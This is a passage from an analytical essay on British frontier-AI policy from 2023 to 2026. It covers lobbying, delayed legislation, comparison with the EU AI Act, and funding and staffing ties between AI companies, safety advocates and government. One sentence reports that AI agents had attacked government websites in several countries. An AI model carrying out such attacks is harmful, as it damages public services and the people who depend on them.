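| OpenAI | Licences (in Washington); better tests, outside experts and international coordination (in London) | A good deal in Washington, unclear in London |
| Anthropic | Reports on large training runs, disclosure of test methods and results, outside auditors | Duties to disclose |
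| Microsoft | Licences for highly capable models and their data centres | A good deal |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Different treatment for foundation models, a national system for reporting incidents | Probably duties to report |
| Centre for the Governance of AI (Anderljung and co-authors) | Standards, registration, reporting and enforcement | A good deal |
| ControlAI | A 20-year ban on building superintelligence | More than any other proposal here |
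| Ada Lovelace Institute | A legal duty on regulators to apply the white paper's principles, compulsory reporting by developers of foundation models | Duties to report |

Microsoft publicly called for tougher rules than the Centre for Long-Term Resilience did. But a company risked little by supporting licensing in 2023, because no British minister was offering to introduce it. Among these groups, only ControlAI demanded a rule that would definitely stop the leading developers from building what they were trying to build.

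Parliament heard from both frontier AI companies and independent safety advocates. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which ran the inquiry, questioned Google DeepMind's Zoubin Ghahramani in November 2023, five weeks after a session with the Ada Lovelace Institute and the trade body techUK.

### Sunak waits for better evidence

In August 2023, the House of Commons science committee called for a "tightly-focussed" AI bill in that November's King's Speech, in which the government announces its planned laws. The committee wanted ministers to act first and refine the rules later, warning that otherwise the European Union and the United States would set the standards that everyone else had to follow.

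In a speech on 26 October, Sunak said the government would not "rush to regulate" AI. He said it had a presumption in favour of innovation, and asked how it could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. The King's Speech that followed contained no AI bill.

His second reason, a new one for an existing policy, was that officials first had to learn what the models could do. This made the Institute's work a condition of any future law. The argument was reasonable in 2023, when even specialists disagreed about how to test for dangerous abilities. But it also allowed ministers to postpone a law for as long as the science remained unsettled, and the companies controlled much of the information needed to settle it.

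The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was less worried about catastrophe than the Prime Minister was. Its *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) says the most immediate security risks over the next three years would probably be "minor to moderate, rather than catastrophic", and notes that some organisations might have an interest in exaggerating or playing down the risks. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee thought the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety, and warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture.

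The peers wanted compulsory safety tests for the highest-risk models, but they did not want a sweeping law on large language models straight away. Their committee was looking for regulatory capture and still shared some of the caution about legislation, so it is hard to treat all such caution as a sign of capture.

In its reply to the white paper consultation, published the same month, the government said it now expected that every country would eventually need to legislate, once it understood the risks better. But the government would do so itself only if it was not confident that existing powers and voluntary measures would be enough. In the week of 17 April 2024, the Financial Times reported that Donelan's officials had begun to draft rules for the most powerful models. If the report was right, the Conservatives were moving towards a law before Labour took office. Sunak called the election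 five weeks later, so nobody can know whether he would have introduced one.

### Labour's promise and the delays

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This wording reflected the debate about frontier AI more than the campaigns about discrimination or surveillance. That is some evidence that the advocates had influenced the agenda, but researchers at the companies had also helped to develop the focus on the most powerful models.

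The promise soon became vaguer. In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new government said it would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for these developers, but it did not list an AI bill. The reported plan was modest. According to the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), press reports indicated that the bill would make the companies' existing voluntary commitments binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into a body at arm's length from ministers.

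In November 2024 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the bill would come within a year. Ministers had hoped to publish it before Christmas, but in February 2025 the Guardian reported that they had delayed it, partly to align themselves with Donald Trump's new administration. In June the newspaper reported a further delay of at least a year, because Kyle wanted a more comprehensive bill that would also deal with copyright.

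Ministers delayed the bill a second time because of a dispute over copyright. They had spent the spring fighting the House of Lords over whether AI companies could train models on creative work without permission. A bill limited to frontier AI would have given peers another chance to raise the issue, so it made some sense to cover both subjects in one bill. But this also turned a short bill that the companies might have accepted into a long one with many more opponents.

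### Meetings and memorandums after July 2024

Technology companies kept their access to ministers under Labour. In August 2024 the Financial Times reported that Kyle had met executives from Google, Microsoft and other large technology companies and told them that the bill would be narrow. A year later the Guardian reported that he and Altman had discussed giving everyone in Britain a premium version of ChatGPT. The idea could have cost up to £2 billion, and Kyle reportedly did not take it very seriously.

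The government also signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. In the government's *Memorandum of understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind*, the company offered British scientists priority access to its latest models for research and promised to work on a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. A minister called the agreement "non-binding" in a written answer recorded in UK Parliament's *Google* (2025). Google also listed what it thought Britain needed to gain more than £400 billion from AI by 2030, with infrastructure, workforce training and universal access at the top.

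Kyle's assurance in 2024 is the most useful of these contacts for tracing influence, because it was about the bill itself. It suggests that ministers cared what the companies thought about the bill's scope. But Kyle told them that a law was coming, so the meeting can't explain why Britain did not pass one. The discussion about ChatGPT subscriptions isn't evidence that Altman asked Kyle to drop the bill.

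The advocates did better with ordinary parliamentarians than with ministers. By December 2025, more than 100 MPs and peers had backed ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on the most powerful systems. But the government controls most of Parliament's time for making laws, so a campaign can attract a lot of support there without getting a bill.

### Should the Institute have legal powers?

Labour's reported plan would have given the Institute a basis in law, but not necessarily any power over companies. An independent body can test only the models that developers choose to share, because it lacks a regulator's power to demand a model and punish a refusal.

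The Tony Blair Institute supported the first idea and opposed the second. It brought together people from industry, academia and civil society to write its September 2024 paper, which advised ministers not to rush. The group thought that regulatory powers would threaten the AI Safety Institute's position as a trusted technical adviser, and compared it to the National Physical Laboratory, which sets measurement standards but does not enforce them. They wanted the AI Safety Institute to develop tests that private firms could use, rather than carry out every test itself.

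They wanted well-resourced developers to have binding legal duties to manage and report risks, with expert bodies setting the technical details. They warned ministers against simply copying the voluntary commitments into an act of Parliament, because companies had not written all of them in a form that a court could enforce. A separate regulator might "eventually" be needed, but those involved disagreed about when.

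The Ada Lovelace Institute argued in 2024 that testing needed legal backing, including powers to obtain information from developers and keep unsafe products off the market. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, reached a similar conclusion in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It identified ten gaps in British protection against AI risks, including no statutory right of access to models, no compulsory incident reporting and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

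Both sides had a reasonable argument, since the Institute does depend on the companies' goodwill. But Byrne's committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation guarantees nothing "when public and company safety assessments differ". If the Institute found a model dangerous and the developer disagreed, a friendly relationship would not settle which of them should decide. The committee thought the government should decide, with Parliament holding it to account.

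The committee also wanted to make AI developers legally responsible for preventing harm and to give people enforceable digital rights. But it acknowledged that American and Chinese firms had developed most of the leading models outside Britain's jurisdiction.

### Pressure for a bill in 2026

By autumn 2026, ministers were hearing calls for a law from several sources. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, asked for an AI bill and a single regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement". Its chair, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, said in the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that no country's approach to AI was fit for purpose.

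This was closer to what the Ada Lovelace Institute and the unions had asked for than to the safety advocates' programme. Rijo (2026) reported in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the 20 recommendations included due diligence duties for developers and for businesses that use their systems, and a ban on software that claims to infer people's emotions. The government had two months to reply.

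Others were more worried about catastrophe. Kelly's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (2026) reports that peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned over what he saw as the companies' failure to act responsibly, and AI agents had reportedly attacked government websites in several countries. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were themselves calling for greater oversight.

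Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at Labour's conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, saying that it lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this argument to lawyers. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said that Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, but probably not prosecution, and can avoid that risk by buying licences. In the closest British case, the photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained its model in Britain. So even if copyright discourages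 British developers, it offers little protection against a dangerous model trained in California.

Ministers were more willing to legislate on cybersecurity. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that in early September they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. On 19 October they tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the King's Speech in May had carried over from the previous session of Parliament. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* said the amendment was meant to find out how cyber incidents involving AI happen and prevent repeats. The details would follow in secondary legislation, after consultation with industry.

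In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) argued that the amendment went much further. If an energy company or data centre relied on a model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier, wherever it was based. Ministers could then inspect the developer, test its systems and penalise it if it refused to cooperate. Smith opposed the clause, so had reason to emphasise its reach, and the government had reason to make it sound routine. If Smith read it correctly, ministers were seeking some of the powers of an AI bill without introducing one.

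Andy Burnham responded mainly through diplomacy. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he wanted Britain to act as a neutral mediator and use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to broker an agreement on AI. In December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) confirmed that common international safeguards would come first and a dedicated British law later.

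An international agreement could reach American and Chinese developers in a way that a British law could not. But waiting for one lets every large AI power influence when Britain acts. Burnham's government had also been slow to join an existing initiative. By 22 September it had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for AI to remain under human control, according to *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (Wingate, 2026).

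### Lobbying, habit or fear of Washington

There are three main explanations for why Britain did not pass a law on frontier AI: the companies lobbied against it, ministers and officials already favoured light regulation, or governments feared losing investment and offending the United States. Each would imply a different timeline of events.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What fits | What does not fit |
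|---|---|---|---|
| Company lobbying | Plans for a law weaken after companies object | Kyle assured companies in 2024 that the bill would be narrow | Light regulation was already policy in 2018; no known objection came just before the delays |
| An older belief in light regulation | Ministers refuse from the start, until a government with different beliefs takes over | Decisions from 2018 to early 2024 | Labour promised binding rules and still did not pass them |
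| Fear over investment and Washington | Plans weaken when American policy turns against regulation | The delay reported in February 2025 | Sunak refused while Washington was tightening its rules; Burnham later sought global rules that Trump opposed |

The older belief best explains Sunak's decision, because the policy went back to Theresa May's government. Fear of Washington does not explain it well. Four days after Sunak declined to rush into regulation, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the US government. A modest British law would have followed the American lead. Sunak may still have worried about investment, which he wanted regardless of who was president.

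Labour had campaigned on binding rules, and Kyle repeated the promise after the election, so the belief in light regulation does not easily explain why the party failed to pass a law. The department's officials may have kept that belief, or Labour may have adopted it once it began to worry about growth. But allowing for these possibilities makes the explanation harder to test, because it would then fit almost any delay.

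American policy better explains the delay in early 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office, JD Vance attacked heavy regulation at the Paris summit three weeks later, and the Guardian reported the British delay before the end of February. But the bill had already missed its original Christmas target, so the delay began before Trump took office. His election in November may have started it, and his taking office may have prolonged it.

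Investment and access to AI models were also reasons for caution. During Trump's state visit in September 2025, American technology companies announced £31 billion of spending in Britain, most of it by Microsoft. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) wrote in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that it was unclear "whether and on what terms" Britain would get the most important AI capabilities, since a few American and Chinese companies controlled them.

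If ministers held back for these reasons, the companies benefited from structural power without having to lobby, which makes the first and third explanations hard to separate. But a minister who drops a bill to avoid a quarrel with Trump is deferring to a foreign government, whose interests may differ from the companies'. In September 2026, for example, the White House wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from British testers.

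Fear of Washington alone does not easily explain Burnham's behaviour. Stan (2026) reported in *'Rise to this moment'* that Burnham used his first speech to the United Nations to announce an AI defence partnership with the United States and to promote global AI rules that Trump rejects. He was evidently prepared to disagree with Trump in public. But proposing principles to the G20 is much less provocative than passing a law that could fine an American company, and Trump could decline to agree to them.

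Of the possible explanations, lobbying fits the dates least well, though private lobbying may have left no public record. The companies had a clear interest in keeping their commitments voluntary, and Kyle's assurance suggests that they could at least influence the bill's scope. But by 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly asking for more oversight and Britain still had no law, which is hard to explain if their opposition was the only obstacle. They may have been asking for a different kind of oversight in private.

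### The European Union passed a law anyway

Companies lobbied hard in Brussels too, where they had most of the registered meetings on AI with senior members of the European Commission in 2023. That June, TIME reported that OpenAI had pressed officials to soften the EU's AI Act, in particular by not automatically treating general-purpose systems as high-risk. In November, the French, German and Italian governments argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on foundation models. France and Germany had promising developers to protect, including Mistral AI in Paris.

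The companies won concessions on the EU's AI Act, including on the point that OpenAI had raised, but they did not stop it. European governments gave the act their final approval on 21 May 2024, the same day that sixteen companies accepted voluntary commitments in Seoul. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

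Heavy lobbying is therefore not enough to prevent a law, and it cannot fully explain why Britain did not pass one. The most important difference was probably that the EU already had a bill. The Commission had proposed its act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the European Parliament later added rules for foundation models, which opponents then had to get removed. Britain had no bill, so opponents of a law only needed to encourage ministers to keep waiting. The same amount of lobbying could therefore have achieved more in London than in Brussels.

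Britain's smaller population also mattered. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain fewer than 70 million, so a developer would lose much less by keeping a product out of Britain than out of the EU. Ministers therefore had some reason to fear that strict rules would lead developers to withhold new models from the country.

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of them in the EU and 7 percent in Britain, relative to their release in the United States. The researchers tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases, counting the two markets separately, mainly to regulation.

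Smith used the 7 percent figure to argue that regulation was already holding Britain back. But the main obstacle was data protection law, especially where companies wanted to train models on personal data. Britain's data protection law is broadly the same as the EU's. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. Britain had never had to wait for the highest-ranked model of the time, whereas Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus.

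These figures do not prove what a British law on frontier AI would do, because the EU's rules for general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the study ended. Still, the evidence up to then gave ministers little reason to think that Britain would lose access to the best models if it passed such a law. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. The researchers thought that American national security policy might now be a bigger barrier than European regulation.

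## Money, shareholdings and jobs that link the two groups

The Centre for the Governance of AI, which studied those delays, counts as an independent safety advocate, but one of its major donors gives away the fortune of an early Anthropic investor. Several other advocates are linked to the companies through donors, jobs or shareholdings. If these links are close enough, the companies and the advocates are not separate groups whose aims can be compared.

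### Grants to the advocates

The donor is Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, whose foundation is called Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy has listed ten grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI up to February 2025, worth about $13 million in all. Four of its grants to British and American advocates fell close to the British decisions:

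| Date | Recipient | Amount | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Center for AI Safety | $4.0 million | The month before its extinction statement |
| May 2023 | Centre for the Governance of AI | $3.0 million | The month of the Downing Street meeting |
| October 2023 | Center for AI Safety | $1.9 million | The month before the Bletchley summit |
| August 2024 | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | £4 million over three years | The month after the election |

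All four grants were for general support, so Open Philanthropy wasn't paying for a particular statement or report. The April grant, listed in Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)*, helped fund the organisation that wrote the extinction statement. But the October grant was an "exit grant" meant to last about a year, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*. It would have been odd for Open Philanthropy to make an exit grant in the month Sunak quoted the statement if it had been running a campaign through the center.

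The Centre for the Governance of AI also had less of this money in 2023 than the table suggests. Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI — General Support (2023)*, updated in July 2024, lists the grant as $3 million. In March 2024, Open Philanthropy had listed the same grant as $1.5 million, so it added half the money well after the events of 2023. The grant in Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support* came too late to affect anything that think tank told ministers in 2023.

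Open Philanthropy also funded people who disagreed with each other. It gave the Tony Blair Institute $636,000 over two years for papers, roundtables and briefings on AI governance. The think tank opposed giving the AI Safety Institute regulatory powers, while Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI had proposed a regulator that could enforce safety standards.

### Investors, directors and housemates

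Open Philanthropy had links to the companies before it had links to British policy. In March 2017 it gave OpenAI, then a nonprofit, $30 million over three years, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, which would let it help shape OpenAI's approach to safety. It also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were advising it and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

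One household therefore included the head of a leading safety funder, the future chief executive of Anthropic and the man who later designed much of the nonprofit proposal for company safety frameworks. Christiano was also a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until April 2024. During the winter after Bletchley he had ties to the British government, to ARC Evals and to Anthropic, one of the companies that the other two were trying to influence.

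Safety donors also helped finance Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led its $124 million investment round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part, according to Anthropic. Tallinn had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, and in 2023 he signed its letter calling for a pause. Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI)* lists a $116,000 grant to the centre that he funded that year. He has described his policy as roughly investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety.

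Sam Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's next funding round, in which his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, invested $500 million. After FTX collapsed, its stake sold for $884 million in 2024, and the money went towards repaying FTX's customers, according to Fortune (2025).

Staff also moved between the funder and the company. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy sat on Anthropic's board until May 2024. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, had joined the company by February 2025. Joe Carlsmith followed in November 2025 to help design the character of its model Claude, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. According to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. That would stop them from profiting personally, but their charitable budget could still grow with the company's value.

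Outsiders know about the shared house only because Open Philanthropy chose to disclose it. Open Philanthropy stopped routinely publishing such relationships in August 2017, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. Grant-makers must still tell it about relatives, partners, close friends and former employers at least once a year, and its lawyers then decide which conflicts need action. The rules are sensible, but outsiders can't check how well they work.

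### What Hogarth did with his shares

Ian Hogarth had links to both groups. He owned shares in Anthropic when he became chair of the 2023 Taskforce, three months after signing the pause letter. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, officials decided that his investments in Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI conflicted directly with the job.

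He sold the first three at prices fixed as of June 2023, when he took over, so he would gain nothing if the British government's actions later made Anthropic more valuable. He arranged to make no personal profit from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty. Officials thought it was outside the scope of the Taskforce's work, but Faculty was one of the Taskforce's partners by October.

Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, his investment firm, but agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies within the Institute's scope. He also agreed not to take part in government purchasing decisions where he had a financial interest, and not to share confidential information with his outside businesses.

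The arrangement dealt well with the most obvious danger, that he might make money from his decisions. The department did not publish the size of the holdings or the dates of the sales, so outsiders can't tell how much money was at stake. The arrangement could not remove his friendships or beliefs, but his record doesn't suggest that he protected Anthropic. While he was chair, the government was still pressing the companies for more access to their models than they wanted to give.

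### From OpenAI and Google DeepMind into government

Jade Leung's career shows how far a former company employee could rise in government. She joined the 2023 Taskforce from OpenAI and became the Institute's chief technology officer. In August 2025 she replaced Matt Clifford as the Prime Minister's AI adviser (Markson, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, 2025). In September 2026 she became the Institute's vice-chair and was also made security adviser to a separate AI Taskforce set up that year (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

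Geoffrey Irving led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined the Institute in April 2024. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he recalls that officials asked him in his first few days to help with the wording of the Seoul commitments. He was working for the state by then, but he had recently left Google DeepMind, and Google signed the commitments in May 2024. His job was to get the technical details right, and nothing suggests that he weakened the commitments. His account is the only first-hand evidence of who worked on the text.

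Irving also came to reject his assumption at DeepMind that most of the safety work worth doing belonged inside the companies. He called it "a bad take" and blamed it partly on his "AI lab blinders". He thought that company safety teams choose from a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of "groupthink". He is now leaving the Institute to start a nonprofit, so he will have worked for a company, the government and an independent research group within about three years.

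Some of the Institute's leaders came mainly from academia or government rather than straight from the companies. Chris Summerfield joined from Oxford University, where he was a professor, but had also been a research scientist at DeepMind. According to Hogarth, Summerfield began collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up. Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director in 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ. Henry de Zoete, who replaced him in August 2026, was an entrepreneur and government adviser, and the new chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, was a career official (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)).

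Having worked for a company doesn't guarantee sympathy for it either. Dex Hunter-Torricke, formerly Google DeepMind's head of global communications, now advises the Treasury as a board member. Interviewed for *Meet The Tech Insiders Advising UK Politicians* (Crowther, 2026), he criticised Westminster's deference to technology companies and accused them of having "massively distorted" the debate.

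### Sunak's job at Anthropic

In 2025 Anthropic offered Sunak a paid, part-time post as a senior adviser. ACOBA, the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs, found that nobody could reasonably see the post as a reward for his decisions in office. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision of his that concerned Anthropic alone. Sunak said the company approached him only after he had stepped down as Leader of the Opposition. He promised to give his pay to the Richmond Project, a charity he had founded with his wife.

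The committee still saw a risk that the job would appear to give Anthropic unfair access and influence, so it imposed conditions. Sunak could not use privileged information from his time as a minister. For two years after leaving office he also could not:

- lobby the British government for Anthropic or use his contacts there to help the company
- start any contact with the government on its behalf
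- advise it on British government bids or contracts
- advise it on anything except strategy, economics and geopolitics, and even then not where the subject conflicted with his work as Prime Minister

These limits expired in July 2026, although MPs are subject to a separate ban on paid lobbying.

The finding about a reward covers less than it appears to. The committee accepted that Sunak had introduced policies that "could be seen as beneficial" to a company such as Anthropic. The Cabinet Office said that Anthropic's agreements with the government came after he left office. The 2025 memorandum did, but in June 2023 Sunak had announced that Anthropic and two other companies had promised access to their models. The Cabinet Office was presumably counting only formal agreements. Even so, Sunak seems unlikely to have made policy in 2023 in the hope of getting this job.

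Sunak also took a post at Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. The article also says that George Osborne, a former chancellor, works for OpenAI, and that Nick Clegg worked for Meta until 2025. Osborne and Clegg had left government years before ChatGPT existed, so their jobs show that companies value political experience but are not evidence about the decisions of 2023.

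### Clifford's move

On 2 September 2026, Clifford announced he was joining Anthropic to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He had stopped advising the Prime Minister more than a year earlier, but he still chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research and holds a commercial licence from Anthropic.

Officials had known of Clifford's plan since 31 July and thought they could manage the conflict. The science minister, McDonald (2026), said that Clifford would take no part in decisions that might benefit Anthropic, and that safeguards would prevent the company from gaining from what he learned at ARIA. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, disagreed. She called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026).

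Clifford resigned from ARIA two days later. He said he did not want his new job to become a distraction, but the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out. *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Jones, 2026) reported that he would stay until 6 November at the government's request. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time.

The Stack quoted Clifford as saying that he joined Anthropic because it took seriously the idea that no single actor should make the decisions that determine AI's impact. According to openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*, British start-ups would now be competing against the man who was supposed to champion them. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy warned that officials who take detailed knowledge of AI policy to a company can weaken the government's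 position when it later wants to argue for caution. But The Next Web pointed out that nobody has accused Clifford of doing anything improper.

### What a later job or a shared donor proves

A later job is weak evidence about an earlier decision, because companies hire former ministers and advisers whether or not they favoured the company while in office. Suppose there was a 30 percent chance that Anthropic would hire Sunak if he had favoured it in the hope of a job, and a 20 percent chance if he had not. These invented figures give a likelihood ratio of 1.5, or less than 2 decibels on Fairfield and Charman's scale, which as a difference in sound would be too small to hear. Evidence that he had discussed a job while in office would be much stronger, but none has emerged.

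Brake's argument is better because it doesn't require past wrongdoing. Ministers and advisers who see their predecessors join Anthropic or OpenAI may become reluctant to offend either company. This would be hard to detect in any single decision.

Shared donors are also ambiguous evidence of influence. Open Philanthropy may fund the Centre for the Governance of AI because they already agree, in which case the grants don't cause either side's opinions. But a donor can decide which opinions have full-time staff to promote them without giving any instructions. A union or rights group without such a donor would find it harder to produce technical proposals at the speed ministers wanted in 2023.

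Loi, Müller and Spielkamp of the German nonprofit AlgorithmWatch make a version of this criticism in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025). They argue that effective altruism and longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions, receive "outsized resources" because both suit Silicon Valley. They write that a focus on extinction leaves current business models alone. In their view, profits are safe if AI remains controllable and no longer matter if it doesn't.

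The argument covers only the catastrophe, not the measures proposed to prevent it. A pause in training would be expensive for investors long before anyone knew whether AI was controllable. The argument works better against company safety frameworks, which let developers continue until they decide that their own thresholds have been crossed.

Other critics worry about experts who hold several positions. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that a supposedly independent panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it assessed. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) focuses on government money. In 2025 Britain planned to give a £720,000 contract, without competition, to Mila, the Canadian research institute that Yoshua Bengio founded, partly because he chaired the international report on AI safety. Bengio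 also joined the board of a British research programme that funds one of his projects. Each arrangement may have been proper, but Kahl objects that nobody has shown that anyone checked their combined effect.

The financial links could become much closer, though this new money cannot explain what British ministers did in 2023. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate that the stock-market flotations of Anthropic and OpenAI could generate $370 billion for philanthropy. An article in The Next Web warned that independent scrutiny would then depend on the value of the companies under scrutiny, and could shrink if their shares fell. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, rejects the idea that it is an arm of Anthropic and told Semafor that "you don't necessarily want" companies to regulate themselves. Transformer's *Anthropic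 employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that some possible recipients are nervous because they remember that recipients had to return grants after FTX collapsed.

For that year, the greater problem is the common pool of experts. A minister who heard similar advice from Leung, Christiano and a company safety team might have counted three independent opinions, although all three came from people trained in much the same places. Agreement between the companies and the advocates is therefore weak evidence that the advice was right. Comparing the two groups is still useful where their demands conflicted. The Future of Life Institute called for a pause despite Tallinn's investment, and Anthropic did not hand over its model weights despite its ties to safety donors.

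### A scale of independence

Since most of these organisations are neither fully independent nor controlled by the companies, a graded scale is more useful than a label. An organisation could earn one point for each of three conditions:

- Money: no frontier AI company, and no donor with a large stake in one, is a major source of its funds.
- People: none of its founders or leaders has recently worked for such a company, advised it, helped to govern it or owned shares in it.
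- Consent: it can do its main work without the companies' cooperation.

In the table, an organisation loses a point only for a documented tie, so the scores are maximums.

| Organisation | Money | People | Consent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ARC Evals (METR) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The Institute (AISI) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Center for AI Safety | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
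| Centre for the Governance of AI | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Apollo Research | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Future of Life Institute | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience, since August 2024 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute, Amnesty International, Trades Union Congress | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The Centre for the Governance of AI loses the point for having no personnel ties to AI companies because its founder, Allan Dafoe, moved to DeepMind in 2021. The Center for AI Safety also loses it because its director, Dan Hendrycks, became a safety adviser to Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in 2023.

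Very different ties can get the same score on this scale, and some scores are debatable. Christiano's seat on Anthropic's trust, for example, was a closer tie than a job someone had left years before. A low score also doesn't predict an organisation's opinions, since the Future of Life Institute has demanded more from the companies than the Ada Lovelace Institute has.

Although taxpayers fund the Institute, it scores no higher than METR. It recruited several leaders from the companies and, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, has no legal power to make them share their models. Organisations that test unreleased models will tend to score badly, because the companies decide who sees those models. Parliament could raise the Institute's score to 2 by giving it a legal right of access to the models, at least for companies subject to British law.
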